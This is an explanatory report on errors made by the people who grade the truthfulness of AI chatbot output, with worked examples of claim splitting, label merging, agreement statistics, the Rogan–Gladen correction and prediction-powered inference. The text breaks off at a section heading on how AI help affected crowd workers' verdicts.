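# When the people who grade AI truthfulness are wrong

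## How people grade whether AI output is true

Factuality grading is the practice of having people judge whether statements from an AI system are true. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent answers that mix true and false statements, and developers want to know how many there are of each. Software now does much of the checking, but developers still test that software against human judgments. These can come from crowd workers paid by the task, trained raters, subject specialists, journalists or professional fact-checkers, all of whom this report calls graders. A grader takes one claim, a single checkable statement from the output, and records a verdict, called a label. The label that a dataset finally treats as correct is the claim's gold label. Graders make mistakes, so some gold labels are wrong.

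### One answer from start to finish

Suppose a chatbot gives this reply: "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and its colour is International Orange. Joseph Strauss designed it. It had the longest suspension span in the world until 1981, when the Humber Bridge opened in England." The first sentence is correct. Whether the second is true depends on what "designed" means, because Strauss was the chief engineer but Charles Ellis and Leon Moisseiff did much of the structural design. The third contains an error, because the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York took the record in 1964.

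The first step is to split the reply into claims, which takes two operations. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) distinguishes decomposition, which divides sentences into smaller parts, from decontextualization, which adds the information a part needs to stand alone. Nobody can check "Joseph Strauss designed it" before replacing "it" with the name of the bridge. Pronouns are the easy case, but Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* that "George Harrison was 25 years old" is also incomplete because it doesn't say when.

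There is no agreed standard for how small the claims should be. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, asked for claims with one fact each but conceded that the idea of an "atomic" claim is subjective. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, show that splitting can continue indefinitely. A statement that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, and eventually into "California exists." They ask instead that the claims follow from the original text, cover everything checkable in it and keep any context that could change a verdict. In the bridge answer, for example, cutting the last sentence just before "until 1981" leaves the claim that the bridge had the longest suspension span in the world. That was once true, so graders would never see the error. *TriQua* (2026)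 describes the opposite drawback of large claims, where one wrong modifier, such as a year, fails the whole claim along with everything correct in it.

Once a reply has been split into separate claims, graders need evidence to check each one. In some projects they search the web freely, and in others the organisers collect the pages beforehand. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese test set, built from chatbot answers, for which the team collected the pages. A language model wrote a search query for each claim, and the team kept up to ten results from a list of approved web domains. They left out PDF files, because these take too long to read, and two fact-checking sites whose articles might reveal the verdict. The graders read the pages in order and stopped once they could decide. These choices are all reasonable, but each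 can cause errors. A true claim documented only in a PDF will look unproven, and a grader who stops at the first page that seems to settle the matter may have relied on a bad page.

Then the grader picks a label. Niwa and colleagues offered five: "Supported" if the evidence shows the claim is correct, "Refuted" if it shows the claim is incorrect, "NotEnoughInfo" if it does not settle the question, "Unevaluable" for opinions and other statements that nobody could verify even in principle, and "Unclear" for claims too garbled to read. For a refuted claim, the grader also marks the shortest piece of text that must be corrected to make the claim true, here the year 1981. Wang and colleagues have graders first record whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, partly supports it, refutes it or is irrelevant. This separates the finding that a page confirms half of a claim from the verdict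 that the claim is true.

Several graders usually label each claim, and someone must then merge their labels. Under the rule that Niwa and colleagues adopted, "Supported" or "Refuted" overrides "NotEnoughInfo", on the ground that only the first two come with evidence. Where "Supported" and "Refuted" conflict, the majority wins. Cases that the rule cannot resolve go to two further people, who discuss them. Here is how it might treat the bridge answer if two of three graders relied on the same careless travel page for the record:

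| Claim | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1937 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Its colour is International Orange | Supported | NotEnoughInfo | NotEnoughInfo | Supported |
| Joseph Strauss designed it | Supported | Refuted | Supported | Supported |
| It had the longest suspension span until 1981 | Supported | Refuted | Supported | Supported |
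| The Humber Bridge opened in England in 1981 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The rule settled the second claim, which a simple majority would have left undecided. For the third, it erased a disagreement that had a real cause. On the fourth, the other graders outvoted the only one who was right, so the dataset now has a wrong gold label.

A careful dataset stores more than the verdict. Niwa and colleagues keep the page's address and the passage the grader relied on. They also keep a reference date, because the truth of many claims changes over time (who runs a company, what a service costs). With that record, someone can later trace the 1981 error back to the travel page, which they couldn't do if the dataset stored only the word "Supported".

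### Support by a document and truth

Depending on the project, graders judge either whether a given document supports a claim or whether the claim is true. The label names often don't make clear which one they judged.

Suppose the grader has a short encyclopedia entry that covers the bridge's opening and its span but not its paint. The entry doesn't support the claim about International Orange, even though the claim is true. A source can also support a false claim, as the travel page does with the claim that the record lasted until 1981.

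Rashkin and colleagues, then at Google, built their guidelines around the first question. Their test is whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the document and s the statement. They deliberately avoid ruling on truth, which would require a separate judgment of how good the source is. This is the right test for a summary, which should contain what the source contains. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) explains why the test fits badly when the document is a bare answer key. In its notation, an answer fails the support test if it makes any claim c that the reference R does not support (R ⊭ c). It fails the truth test only if the reference contradicts a claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or if some specific, checkable detail is false. The two tests give different results when an answer is correct and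 adds a true detail that the short reference lacks. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of France and the reference is just "Paris", the reply "Paris, the capital of France" already goes beyond the reference.

Some projects ask both whether a claim matches its source and whether it is true. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gives each claim one label for its fit with the retrieved text and another for its truth. In *ExpertQA* (2023), Malaviya, Lee and colleagues had specialists judge separately whether the evidence supports a claim, whether every word of the claim is correct, and whether the source is reliable. The question about correctness had five possible answers, from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", so graders could record doubt. Asking these questions separately takes more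 time per claim, but it prevents later users from taking "not in the document" to mean "false".

### What the labels are for

The most visible use is scoring models. A common score is factual precision, which *FactCorrector* (2026) defines as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims in the answer. On the gold labels in the table, the bridge answer scores five out of five, or 100%. The same answer scores four out of five, or 80%, if the label on the 1981 claim is corrected, and three out of four, or 75%, if the claim about Strauss is also set aside as undecidable.

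People also use labels to test automatic checkers, which are programs that judge claims without human help. Wang and colleagues built their dataset for this purpose. A wrong gold label reverses the score for that item. For example, a checker that correctly rejects the 1981 claim loses a point, while one that accepts it gains a point.

Finally, developers use labels to train new models. They fit a reward model to human judgments, then use its scores to guide another model's training. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, that such training depends on people judging outputs accurately, including whether they are factual. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying the Verifiers* that developers also use automatic checkers as reward models. A grader's mistake can therefore reach a new model directly or through a checker that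 learned from it.

### False alarms and misses

A grader who judges truth can go wrong in two ways.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader marks it true or supported** | Correct | Miss |
| **Grader marks it false or unsupported** | False alarm | Correct |

Marking the International Orange claim "unsupported" is a false alarm, and accepting the 1981 claim is a miss. False alarms make a model look worse than it is and, in training, penalise it for true statements, while misses make it look better than it is and reward it for false ones. A single accuracy figure mixes the two errors, so statisticians report them separately, as sensitivity (here, the share of false claims that a grader catches) and specificity (the share of true claims that a grader lets through). The phrase "false positive" can refer to either error. Valjakka and colleagues count a hallucination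 as the positive case, so their false positive is a false alarm, but where "true" is the positive case, a false positive is a miss.

Labels in the middle of the scale complicate the table. Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues could choose "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution", and the analysis counted all of these except "Accurate" as "Inaccurate". It treated "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer whether or not the sentence was true. A two-way score needs a rule like this, but this one records a false alarm when a rater searched for the bridge's colour, found nothing and chose "Unsupported", even though that rater never said the claim was false.

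A false alarm can arise even when no grader makes a mistake. If the question was whether the encyclopedia entry supports the colour claim, "no" is the correct answer. The false alarm occurs when someone later takes that label to mean the claim is false.

### Error, ambiguity and reasonable disagreement

Two graders can give the same claim different labels without either making a mistake if the claim is ambiguous. A grader who takes "designed" in the claim about Strauss to mean "led the engineering of" marks the claim true, while one who takes it to mean "worked out the structure of" may mark it false. More careful grading will not remove this disagreement, because it comes from the claim's wording.

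Seo and colleagues sort such cases into four main kinds. Some involve knowledge the document leaves unstated, for instance that "Red Devils" is a name for Manchester United. Others involve words or grammar with more than one meaning, documents that give only part of the needed information, or numbers, as when the document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives graders labels for two of these situations. "Out-Dependent" marks a sentence that follows from the document only with outside knowledge, such as the fact that a golfer who wears the green jacket has won the Masters Tournament. "Ambiguous" marks a sentence whose readings deserve different labels. For example, if a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", the year may date the protests or the move. Metropolitansky and Larson discard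 a sentence before grading if readers would probably disagree about its meaning even when given the context. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves part of the model's output ungraded.

Graders can reasonably disagree even when they agree on what a claim means. Two historians may agree that "designed" means doing the structural work, read the same records and still divide the credit between Strauss and Ellis differently. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats a label as legitimate variation if the grader had valid reasons for it, and as an error otherwise. The paper applies this distinction to a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four graders gave a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. A month or more later, the same graders judged all the explanations, including their own, with names removed. A label counted as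 an error if none of the graders who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. The test is fair to minority views but lenient, since a grader who holds the same false belief both times passes.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement, like a reading from an imperfect instrument. In its basic model, the recorded label reflects the true value plus error from the difficulty of the item, the grader's lasting tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. For example, a grader without medical knowledge marks as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and does so again on a second attempt. Another grader correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but later marks the same claim false because of tiredness or distraction. Repeating the question exposes the second mistake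 but not the first. Another version of the model allows the true value to differ between graders, which suits questions such as whether a remark is offensive. A single shared truth is the natural assumption for questions such as what year a bridge lost a record.

### Wrong compared with what

Even when a claim is true or false for everyone, nobody can check a grader's label against the truth directly. To call a grader wrong, someone must compare the label with another judgment that they have more reason to trust. That judgment may rest on better sources, more time, specialist knowledge or a discussion among several people.

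Projects differ in the reference they use to judge graders' labels. Jain and colleagues score their raters against labels from other people they describe as high-quality raters. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) measures junior fact-checkers' errors against the labels agreed after a senior colleague's review. Valjakka and colleagues state that "true" in their work means correct under their grading procedure, and they do not claim to have an outside oracle. Chew and colleagues compare the same labels first with the consensus and then with each grader's own later opinion, so a label can be an error by one standard but not the other.

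Errors in the reference therefore affect every measured error rate for graders. If the reference is wrong on 5 claims in 100 and a grader is right on all 100, the grader's measured error rate will be 5%. Errors in the reference can also make the measured rate too low, which is harder to notice. If the people who made the reference used the same travel page as the grader, both will wrongly say that the bridge held its record until 1981, and the comparison will show no error.

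## Measuring how often graders are wrong, and correcting a score for it

An organiser can measure how often graders are wrong by comparing their labels with more trustworthy ones. To get those, the organiser can plant claims with known answers, have better-equipped people regrade a random sample, or have them regrade only the claims where a model's label differs from the graders'. All three methods take less work than regrading everything, but they all miss some errors. The organiser can then use the measured error rates to correct a model's score, although this often requires more precise rates than a project has.

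### Hidden known-answer items

In known-answer testing, the organiser mixes claims with established answers in with the ordinary ones, without marking them, and counts how many of them each grader gets right. Most of the work is in making these items. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made theirs for long research reports written by AI systems. For the false items, they took real sentences from the reports and inserted the kinds of errors they had seen models make, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. This takes fairly little work, because the team only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. For the true items, they chose sentences that made a narrow factual claim and explicitly cited a source. A language model and then a person checked that the source supported each one.

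About a quarter of the claims in each batch were hidden tests. Graders knew that hidden tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them, which may have made them more careful than usual. After the grading, the team revealed the tests and checked their answers by asking the graders to confirm them.

The graders, all PhD-level specialists, labelled 60.8% of the 143 hidden items correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n items is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here the square root is √(0.608 × 0.392/143), or 0.041, so the interval is 60.8% plus or minus 8 points, roughly 53% to 69%. Halving its width would take four times as many items. The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if a few graders made most of the mistakes.

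A single accuracy figure also depends on the mix of true and false items. Of the 143 items, 120 were planted errors, whereas only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. The 87 correct answers could be 67 planted errors caught and 20 true claims passed, or 78 and 9. On the ordinary mix of claims, graders with the first split would be right about 79% of the time, and graders with the second about 46%. Anyone reporting a known-answer test should therefore give separate results for true and false items. Even then, the false-alarm rate here would be very uncertain, because only 23 items were true.

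Known-answer items also can't show how well graders judge claims unlike the planted ones. An inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes by itself. If the true items are narrow sentences with good citations, they are easier to confirm than sweeping sentences without them, and the test will probably understate how often graders mark true claims as false in ordinary work.

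### Blind regrading of a random sample

Regrading uses claims the graders have already labelled, so it needs no artificial items. The organiser picks some of these claims at random and gives them, with the labels hidden, to people with more time, better sources or more knowledge. Comparing the two sets of labels gives an estimate of the graders' false alarms and misses on real claims.

The second graders must not see the first label or a model's verdict, because either could sway them. Huang and colleagues showed their specialists an AI agent's verdicts and asked them to review them. The reported percentages correspond to 23 hidden items on which the specialist had been right and the agent wrong. The specialist kept the right answer on 19 of them and switched to the wrong one on 4.

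A random sample is inefficient when one kind of claim is rare. If 5% of a model's claims are false, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 false ones. If the original graders caught 10 of those, their catch rate is 67%, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 85%. The same sample contains about 285 true claims, so it gives a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate. Blind regrading also misses any mistake that the second graders repeat.

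### Regrading only the disagreements

Many teams save money by having a model label the same claims and regrading only those where the model disagrees with the recorded label. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this with four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. They combined the verdicts of four language models, each run with four different prompts. Two of the researchers then regraded the disputed examples independently, in shuffled order and without seeing either label, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. The team kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it.

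Regrading only the claims where the grader and the model disagree finds wrong labels quickly, but it doesn't measure how many there are. If the grader and the model make the same mistake, they agree, and nobody checks the claim again. The number of errors found is therefore only a lower bound, even if the regraders never make a mistake.

In *DeepFact*, the specialists at first got 56 of the 143 hidden items wrong, or 39%. The first AI agent whose verdicts they reviewed was right on 40 of those 56 and wrong on the other 16. With a two-way label of supported or unsupported, the specialists and the agent would have agreed on those 16, so regrading only the disagreements could have exposed at most 40 errors, or 28% of the items. Huang and colleagues could detect the other 16 only because they had planted items with known answers.

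The design also favours the model that picks the claims to regrade. With two possible labels, regrading a disagreement either keeps the old label or changes it to the model's, so the model's measured accuracy can rise but cannot fall. Nahum and colleagues report that their combined models scored 0.72 against the original labels and 0.83 against the corrected ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Part of that gain is surely real, since blind regraders sided with the models. But the models may also have been wrong on claims where they agreed with the original label, and regrading only the disagreements could not reveal those errors.

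Medical researchers call this problem discrepancy analysis, in which a laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect older one and runs a third test only on patients whose results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, notes that experts typically advise against it because the estimates are biased. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a third test of 86 conflicting results, which matched the new system in 55 and the older test in 31. The laboratory team did not reclassify any result, partly because it had run the third test only on the conflicts.

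The remedy is to regrade some of the agreements too. Suppose a model disagrees with 100 of 1,000 labels. Careful graders check random samples of 50 of the disagreements and 90 of the 900 agreements, and find 20 wrong labels in the first sample and 3 in the second. Scaling up gives an estimated 40 wrong labels among the disagreements and 30 among the agreements, for an overall error rate of 7%. Counting only the disagreements would have given 4%. The estimate of 30 is uncertain because it is based on only three wrong labels, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 84. Even so, there may be nearly as many wrong labels among the agreements as among the disagreements.

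In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weighted sampling by grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. The estimates stayed close to the truth even though the models misjudged their own accuracy, because confidence was used only to group the answers, and human labels determined which were correct. How the team divided the labels between groups mattered more. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when the team gave every group the same number and 2.5 points when it gave larger groups more.

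### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many projects skip all of this and report only how often their graders agree. Raw agreement can look high for a trivial reason. If two graders each mark 90% of claims true without reading them, they will agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

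Suppose two pairs of graders each label 100 claims, with these results:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the claim true | 85 | 50 |
| Only the first grader marks it true | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader marks it true | 5 | 5 |
| Both mark the claim false | 5 | 40 |
| Agreement (pₒ) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (pₑ) | 82% | 50.5% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Claims on which both graders are wrong | 0 | 30 |
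| Accuracy of each grader | 95% | 65% |

Each grader in Pair A marks 90 claims true, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Each grader in Pair B marks 55 true, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505, and kappa is 0.80. Pair B has a much higher kappa, but its graders could still be less accurate. Suppose they relied on one outdated reference book and made the same 30 mistakes, while Pair A made no shared mistakes. If the graders in each pair were right equally often on the ten claims they disagreed on, each grader in Pair A would be right on 95 claims and each in Pair B on 65. The first seven rows of the table would not show this difference.

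Nahum and colleagues found unanimous errors in practice. They had three crowd workers label each of 400 examples. Of the examples that all three workers called consistent with the source, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original label and the corrected one. The workers agreed 60.5% of the time overall, but their Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for more than two graders, was 0.074, barely above chance. The two experts agreed 75.7% of the time before discussion, with a kappa of 0.486, and 93.2% of the time afterwards, with a kappa of 0.851. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the experts worked only on disputed examples, which are harder. The experts' agreement after discussion is also weak evidence of their accuracy, because the discussion was meant to produce agreement.

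Low agreement is still a useful warning, because if two graders give opposite verdicts on an unambiguous claim, one of them must be wrong. High agreement doesn't show as strongly that graders are right, since they can agree and both be wrong. Methods that infer each grader's reliability from agreement alone have the same weakness.

### Why most flagged claims can be true

Suppose 95% of a model's claims are true, and its graders have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 92%. In other words, they catch 70% of the false claims but also mark 8% of the true ones false. For 1,000 claims, the result is:

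| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders flag as false | 76 | 35 | 111 |
| Graders pass as true | 874 | 15 | 889 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The graders flag 11.1% of the claims, more than twice the true error rate of 5%. They are right on 909 of 1,000 claims, but 76 of the 111 claims they flag, or about 68%, are true. There are 19 true claims for every false one, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

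The problem grows as models improve. If the graders stay the same, the figures change like this:

| Share of claims that are false | Share that graders flag | Share of flagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% | 31% |
| 10% | 14.2% | 51% |
| 5% | 11.1% | 68% |
| 2% | 9.2% | 85% |
| 1% | 8.6% | 92% |

When a model cuts its true error rate from 20% to 1%, its measured error rate falls only from 20.4% to 8.6%. Graders would still mark 8% of a perfect model's answers as wrong. Graders who were accurate enough to rank weak models may therefore be unable to tell strong ones apart.

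The direction of the bias depends on how many of the model's claims are false. With these graders, the measured and true error rates are equal when about 21% of the claims are false. Below that level, the graders make the model look worse than it is, and above it they make it look better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this crossover for language models that grade other models' answers. The paper counts a correct answer as the positive case, so its "sensitivity" is called "specificity" here, and vice versa.

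Rechecking the flagged claims would remove many of the false alarms, but it would not find the 15 false claims that the graders passed. Without those claims, the corrected rate would be 3.5%, which is too low.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the graders' error rates are known, the true share of false claims can be calculated with simple algebra. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and several recent papers apply it to language models used as graders. The only information it requires about the graders is their error rates, so it works equally well when the graders are people.

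Let x be the true share of false claims, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and f the share that graders flag. Flags come from false claims that graders catch and from true claims that they wrongly reject:

f = s·x + (1 − c)(1 − x)

Collecting the terms in x gives f = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)·x, and solving for x gives the correction:

x = (f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, f is 0.111, the false-alarm rate 1 − c is 0.08, and s + c − 1 is 0.62. The result is 0.031/0.62, or 0.05, the true 5%. The correction subtracts the flags a perfect model would receive, then scales up the rest. It corrects only the total and doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

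The denominator, s + c − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect graders and 0 for graders who flag true and false claims equally often. At 0 the labels contain no information about x, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random grading as a condition for using the correction.

### How error rates upset the correction

In practice, nobody knows s and c exactly. Suppose graders flag 11.1% of claims and the organiser's estimate of their false-alarm rate is slightly off:

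| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected share of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 70% | 8.0% |
| 8% | 70% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 70% | 1.8% |
| 12% | 70% | −1.6% |
| 8% | 60% | 6.0% |
| 8% | 80% | 4.3% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate by two points gives a corrected figure of 8.0%, while raising it by two points gives 1.8% and raising it by four gives an impossible negative number. Changes in sensitivity matter far less because so few of the claims are false.

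Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the resulting uncertainty. With n claims to score, and with t true and u false claims of known status on which to measure the graders, the variance of the corrected share is:

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − x)²·c(1 − c)/t + x²·s(1 − s)/u ] / (s + c − 1)²

Suppose the organiser scores 1,000 claims and has 200 true and 200 false known-answer items. The formula gives 5% plus or minus 6.6 points, so the organiser cannot rule out that the model is perfect. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the term for specificity. A formula in the paper by Choi and colleagues implies that the best split in this example is about eleven true items for every false one. With 367 true items and 33 false ones, the margin shrinks to 5.4 points. A known-answer set made up mostly of planted errors is therefore good for testing whether graders are paying attention but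 poorly suited to correcting the score of an accurate model.

Comparing two models is harder still, because graders may judge one model's claims better than the other's. Suppose 5% of model A's claims and 5% of model B's are false, and graders catch 70% of the false claims from each. B writes about more obscure subjects, so graders wrongly reject 10% of its true claims but only 8% of A's. In total, they flag 11.1% of A's claims and 13.0% of B's as false. An organiser who applies A's error rates to both models will estimate that 5.0% of A's claims and 8.1% of B's are false. The correction widens the gap between two equally accurate models from 1.9 percentage points to 3.1.

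Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with language models as the graders. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw labels from one automatic grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates widened this deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

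Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. On mathematics questions, the shared correction gave a misleading result even though the two models' J values did not differ significantly. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. This advice seems right for human graders too, although the differences may not be the same size as those found with automatic graders.

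### When careful labels alone do better

Measuring a grader's error rates takes careful labels, and an organiser could use those same labels to score the model directly. Choi and colleagues compare the two plans by dividing the number of careful labels a direct check needs by the number an equally precise correction needs. A ratio above 1 means the correction needs fewer careful labels.

They tried 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, with one language model grading another's answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in only 6 of them, and the highest was 1.45. On a second test with images, no pairing had a ratio above 1. An accurate grader could still have a low ratio. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was only 0.25. These figures make the correction look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the cost of automatic grading and of finding enough right and wrong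 answers to test the grader on.

For the human graders in the running example, the same formula gives about 0.23. Correcting their labels would take more than four times as many careful labels as grading a random sample carefully. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for seven automatic graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, but a different one on an easier test. The correction makes most sense when careful labels already exist, or when one set of measured error rates can be used to correct many scores.

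### Combining a few careful labels with many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of label. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a small set of measurements and a large set of machine predictions. It requires no assumptions about how the predictions go wrong. In factuality grading, careful labels can serve as the measurements and ordinary graders' labels as the predictions.

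Suppose ordinary graders label 10,500 claims from one model, and careful graders also label 500 of these, chosen at random. The ordinary graders flag 11.1% of the other 10,000 claims as false. Among the 500, they flag 56 (11.2%), while the careful graders find 25 false claims (5.0%). The ordinary graders therefore overstate the error rate by 6.2 points in the sample. Subtracting this from 11.1% gives an estimate of 4.9%. This method doesn't require working out sensitivity or specificity, because the 6.2-point difference is the net effect of both kinds of grading error.

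The estimate is unbiased but can be imprecise. A variance formula from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a margin of about 2.7 points in this example. The 500 careful labels alone would give 5.0% with a margin of 1.9 points. Adding the 10,000 cheap labels makes the estimate less precise because they differ from the careful ones so often that the subtraction adds more noise than it removes.

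*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the cheap labels an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = careful rate in the sample + λ × (cheap rate elsewhere − cheap rate in the sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the careful labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that because the careful sample is random, the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the cheap labels are biased. The best λ depends on how strongly the cheap and careful labels are correlated. Here it is about 0.28, which reduces the margin to 1.7 points. Matching that with careful labels alone would take about 607 claims, so the 10,000 cheap labels reduce the margin as much as roughly 107 more careful labels would.

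More accurate cheap labels can replace far more careful ones. If the ordinary graders caught 90% of false claims and rejected only 1% of true ones, the margin would be about 1.1 points, and their labels would replace more than 1,100 careful ones. An organiser can do this calculation before hiring anyone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for finding how many careful labels a study needs.

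Chen and colleagues prove that even the original version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when the carefully checked claims are a random sample of those to score. Lee and colleagues stress that condition, which fails if the organiser reuses the old sample for a new model. Suppose only 1% of the new model's claims are false, but the graders flag 8.6%. Subtracting the old overstatement of about 6 points gives roughly 2.5%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 1%, provided that the graders' error rates have not changed. In Fiedler's biology case they changed badly, so it is safer to check a fresh sample carefully for each model. Even then, very poor graders can leave a large error. In the biology case, *PPI++* with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

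All these methods treat the careful labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, drop this assumption by adding an adjudicator. Every item gets an automatic label, two people label a random subset, and the adjudicator decides the label for a random part of that subset. The method uses the adjudicated items to adjust the human labels, then uses the adjusted human labels to correct the automatic ones. The adjudicator may concentrate on items where the two people disagree, but must also review some where they agree, so that the estimate accounts for errors both people make. Each adjudicated item is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an agreed item with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

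In simulations and in tests on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, as long as the ordinary human labels were informative. Its confidence intervals also remained reliable. The method still treats the adjudicator's verdict as the truth, so any mistake the adjudicator shares with everyone else remains in the final figure.

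## Crowd workers as graders, with and without AI help

Crowd workers, recruited through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, supply many of the cheap labels that later need correcting. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how well these workers judge the accuracy of AI output, then tested whether an AI fact-checker could help them. Some kinds of help made the workers more accurate, but others led them to repeat the AI's mistakes. The benefits faded as the workers gained practice.

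### How often the workers were right

The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the gold label. The team discarded any sentence that at least one rater thought contained nothing to check, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

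In the first wave, 475 Prolific workers, selected for general competence rather than fact-checking skill, graded the sentences after a short tutorial and a quiz. They could search the web and graded about 25 sentences an hour. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received 5.5 labels on average, and the majority label was right 80.6% of the time. Voting would have improved accuracy more if the workers had made their mistakes independently.

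An AI rater did better, at 87.7%. Jain and colleagues built it by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on worked examples from trained raters. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains how they bear on each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict.

All these figures are overall accuracy, so an organiser can't put them into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

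### Routing by AI confidence

People can still improve on a more accurate AI if they do better than it on sentences that can be identified in advance. Jain and colleagues picked those sentences by the AI's confidence, the share of its valid runs that gave the most common verdict. If 20 of 33 runs give "Accurate" and 13 give "Inaccurate", the confidence is 0.61. They sent sentences at 0.62 or below to people and kept the AI's verdict for the rest.

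That left 280 sentences, or 15%, for the workers. Their majority label was right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the reported totals imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the workers' majority about 82%. The effect of routing is simple to calculate:

change in accuracy = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

Here the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 points, which raises the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. Routing corrected about 30 more sentences than it made wrong.

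The team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which it scored the result, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### What AI help did to the workers' verdicts

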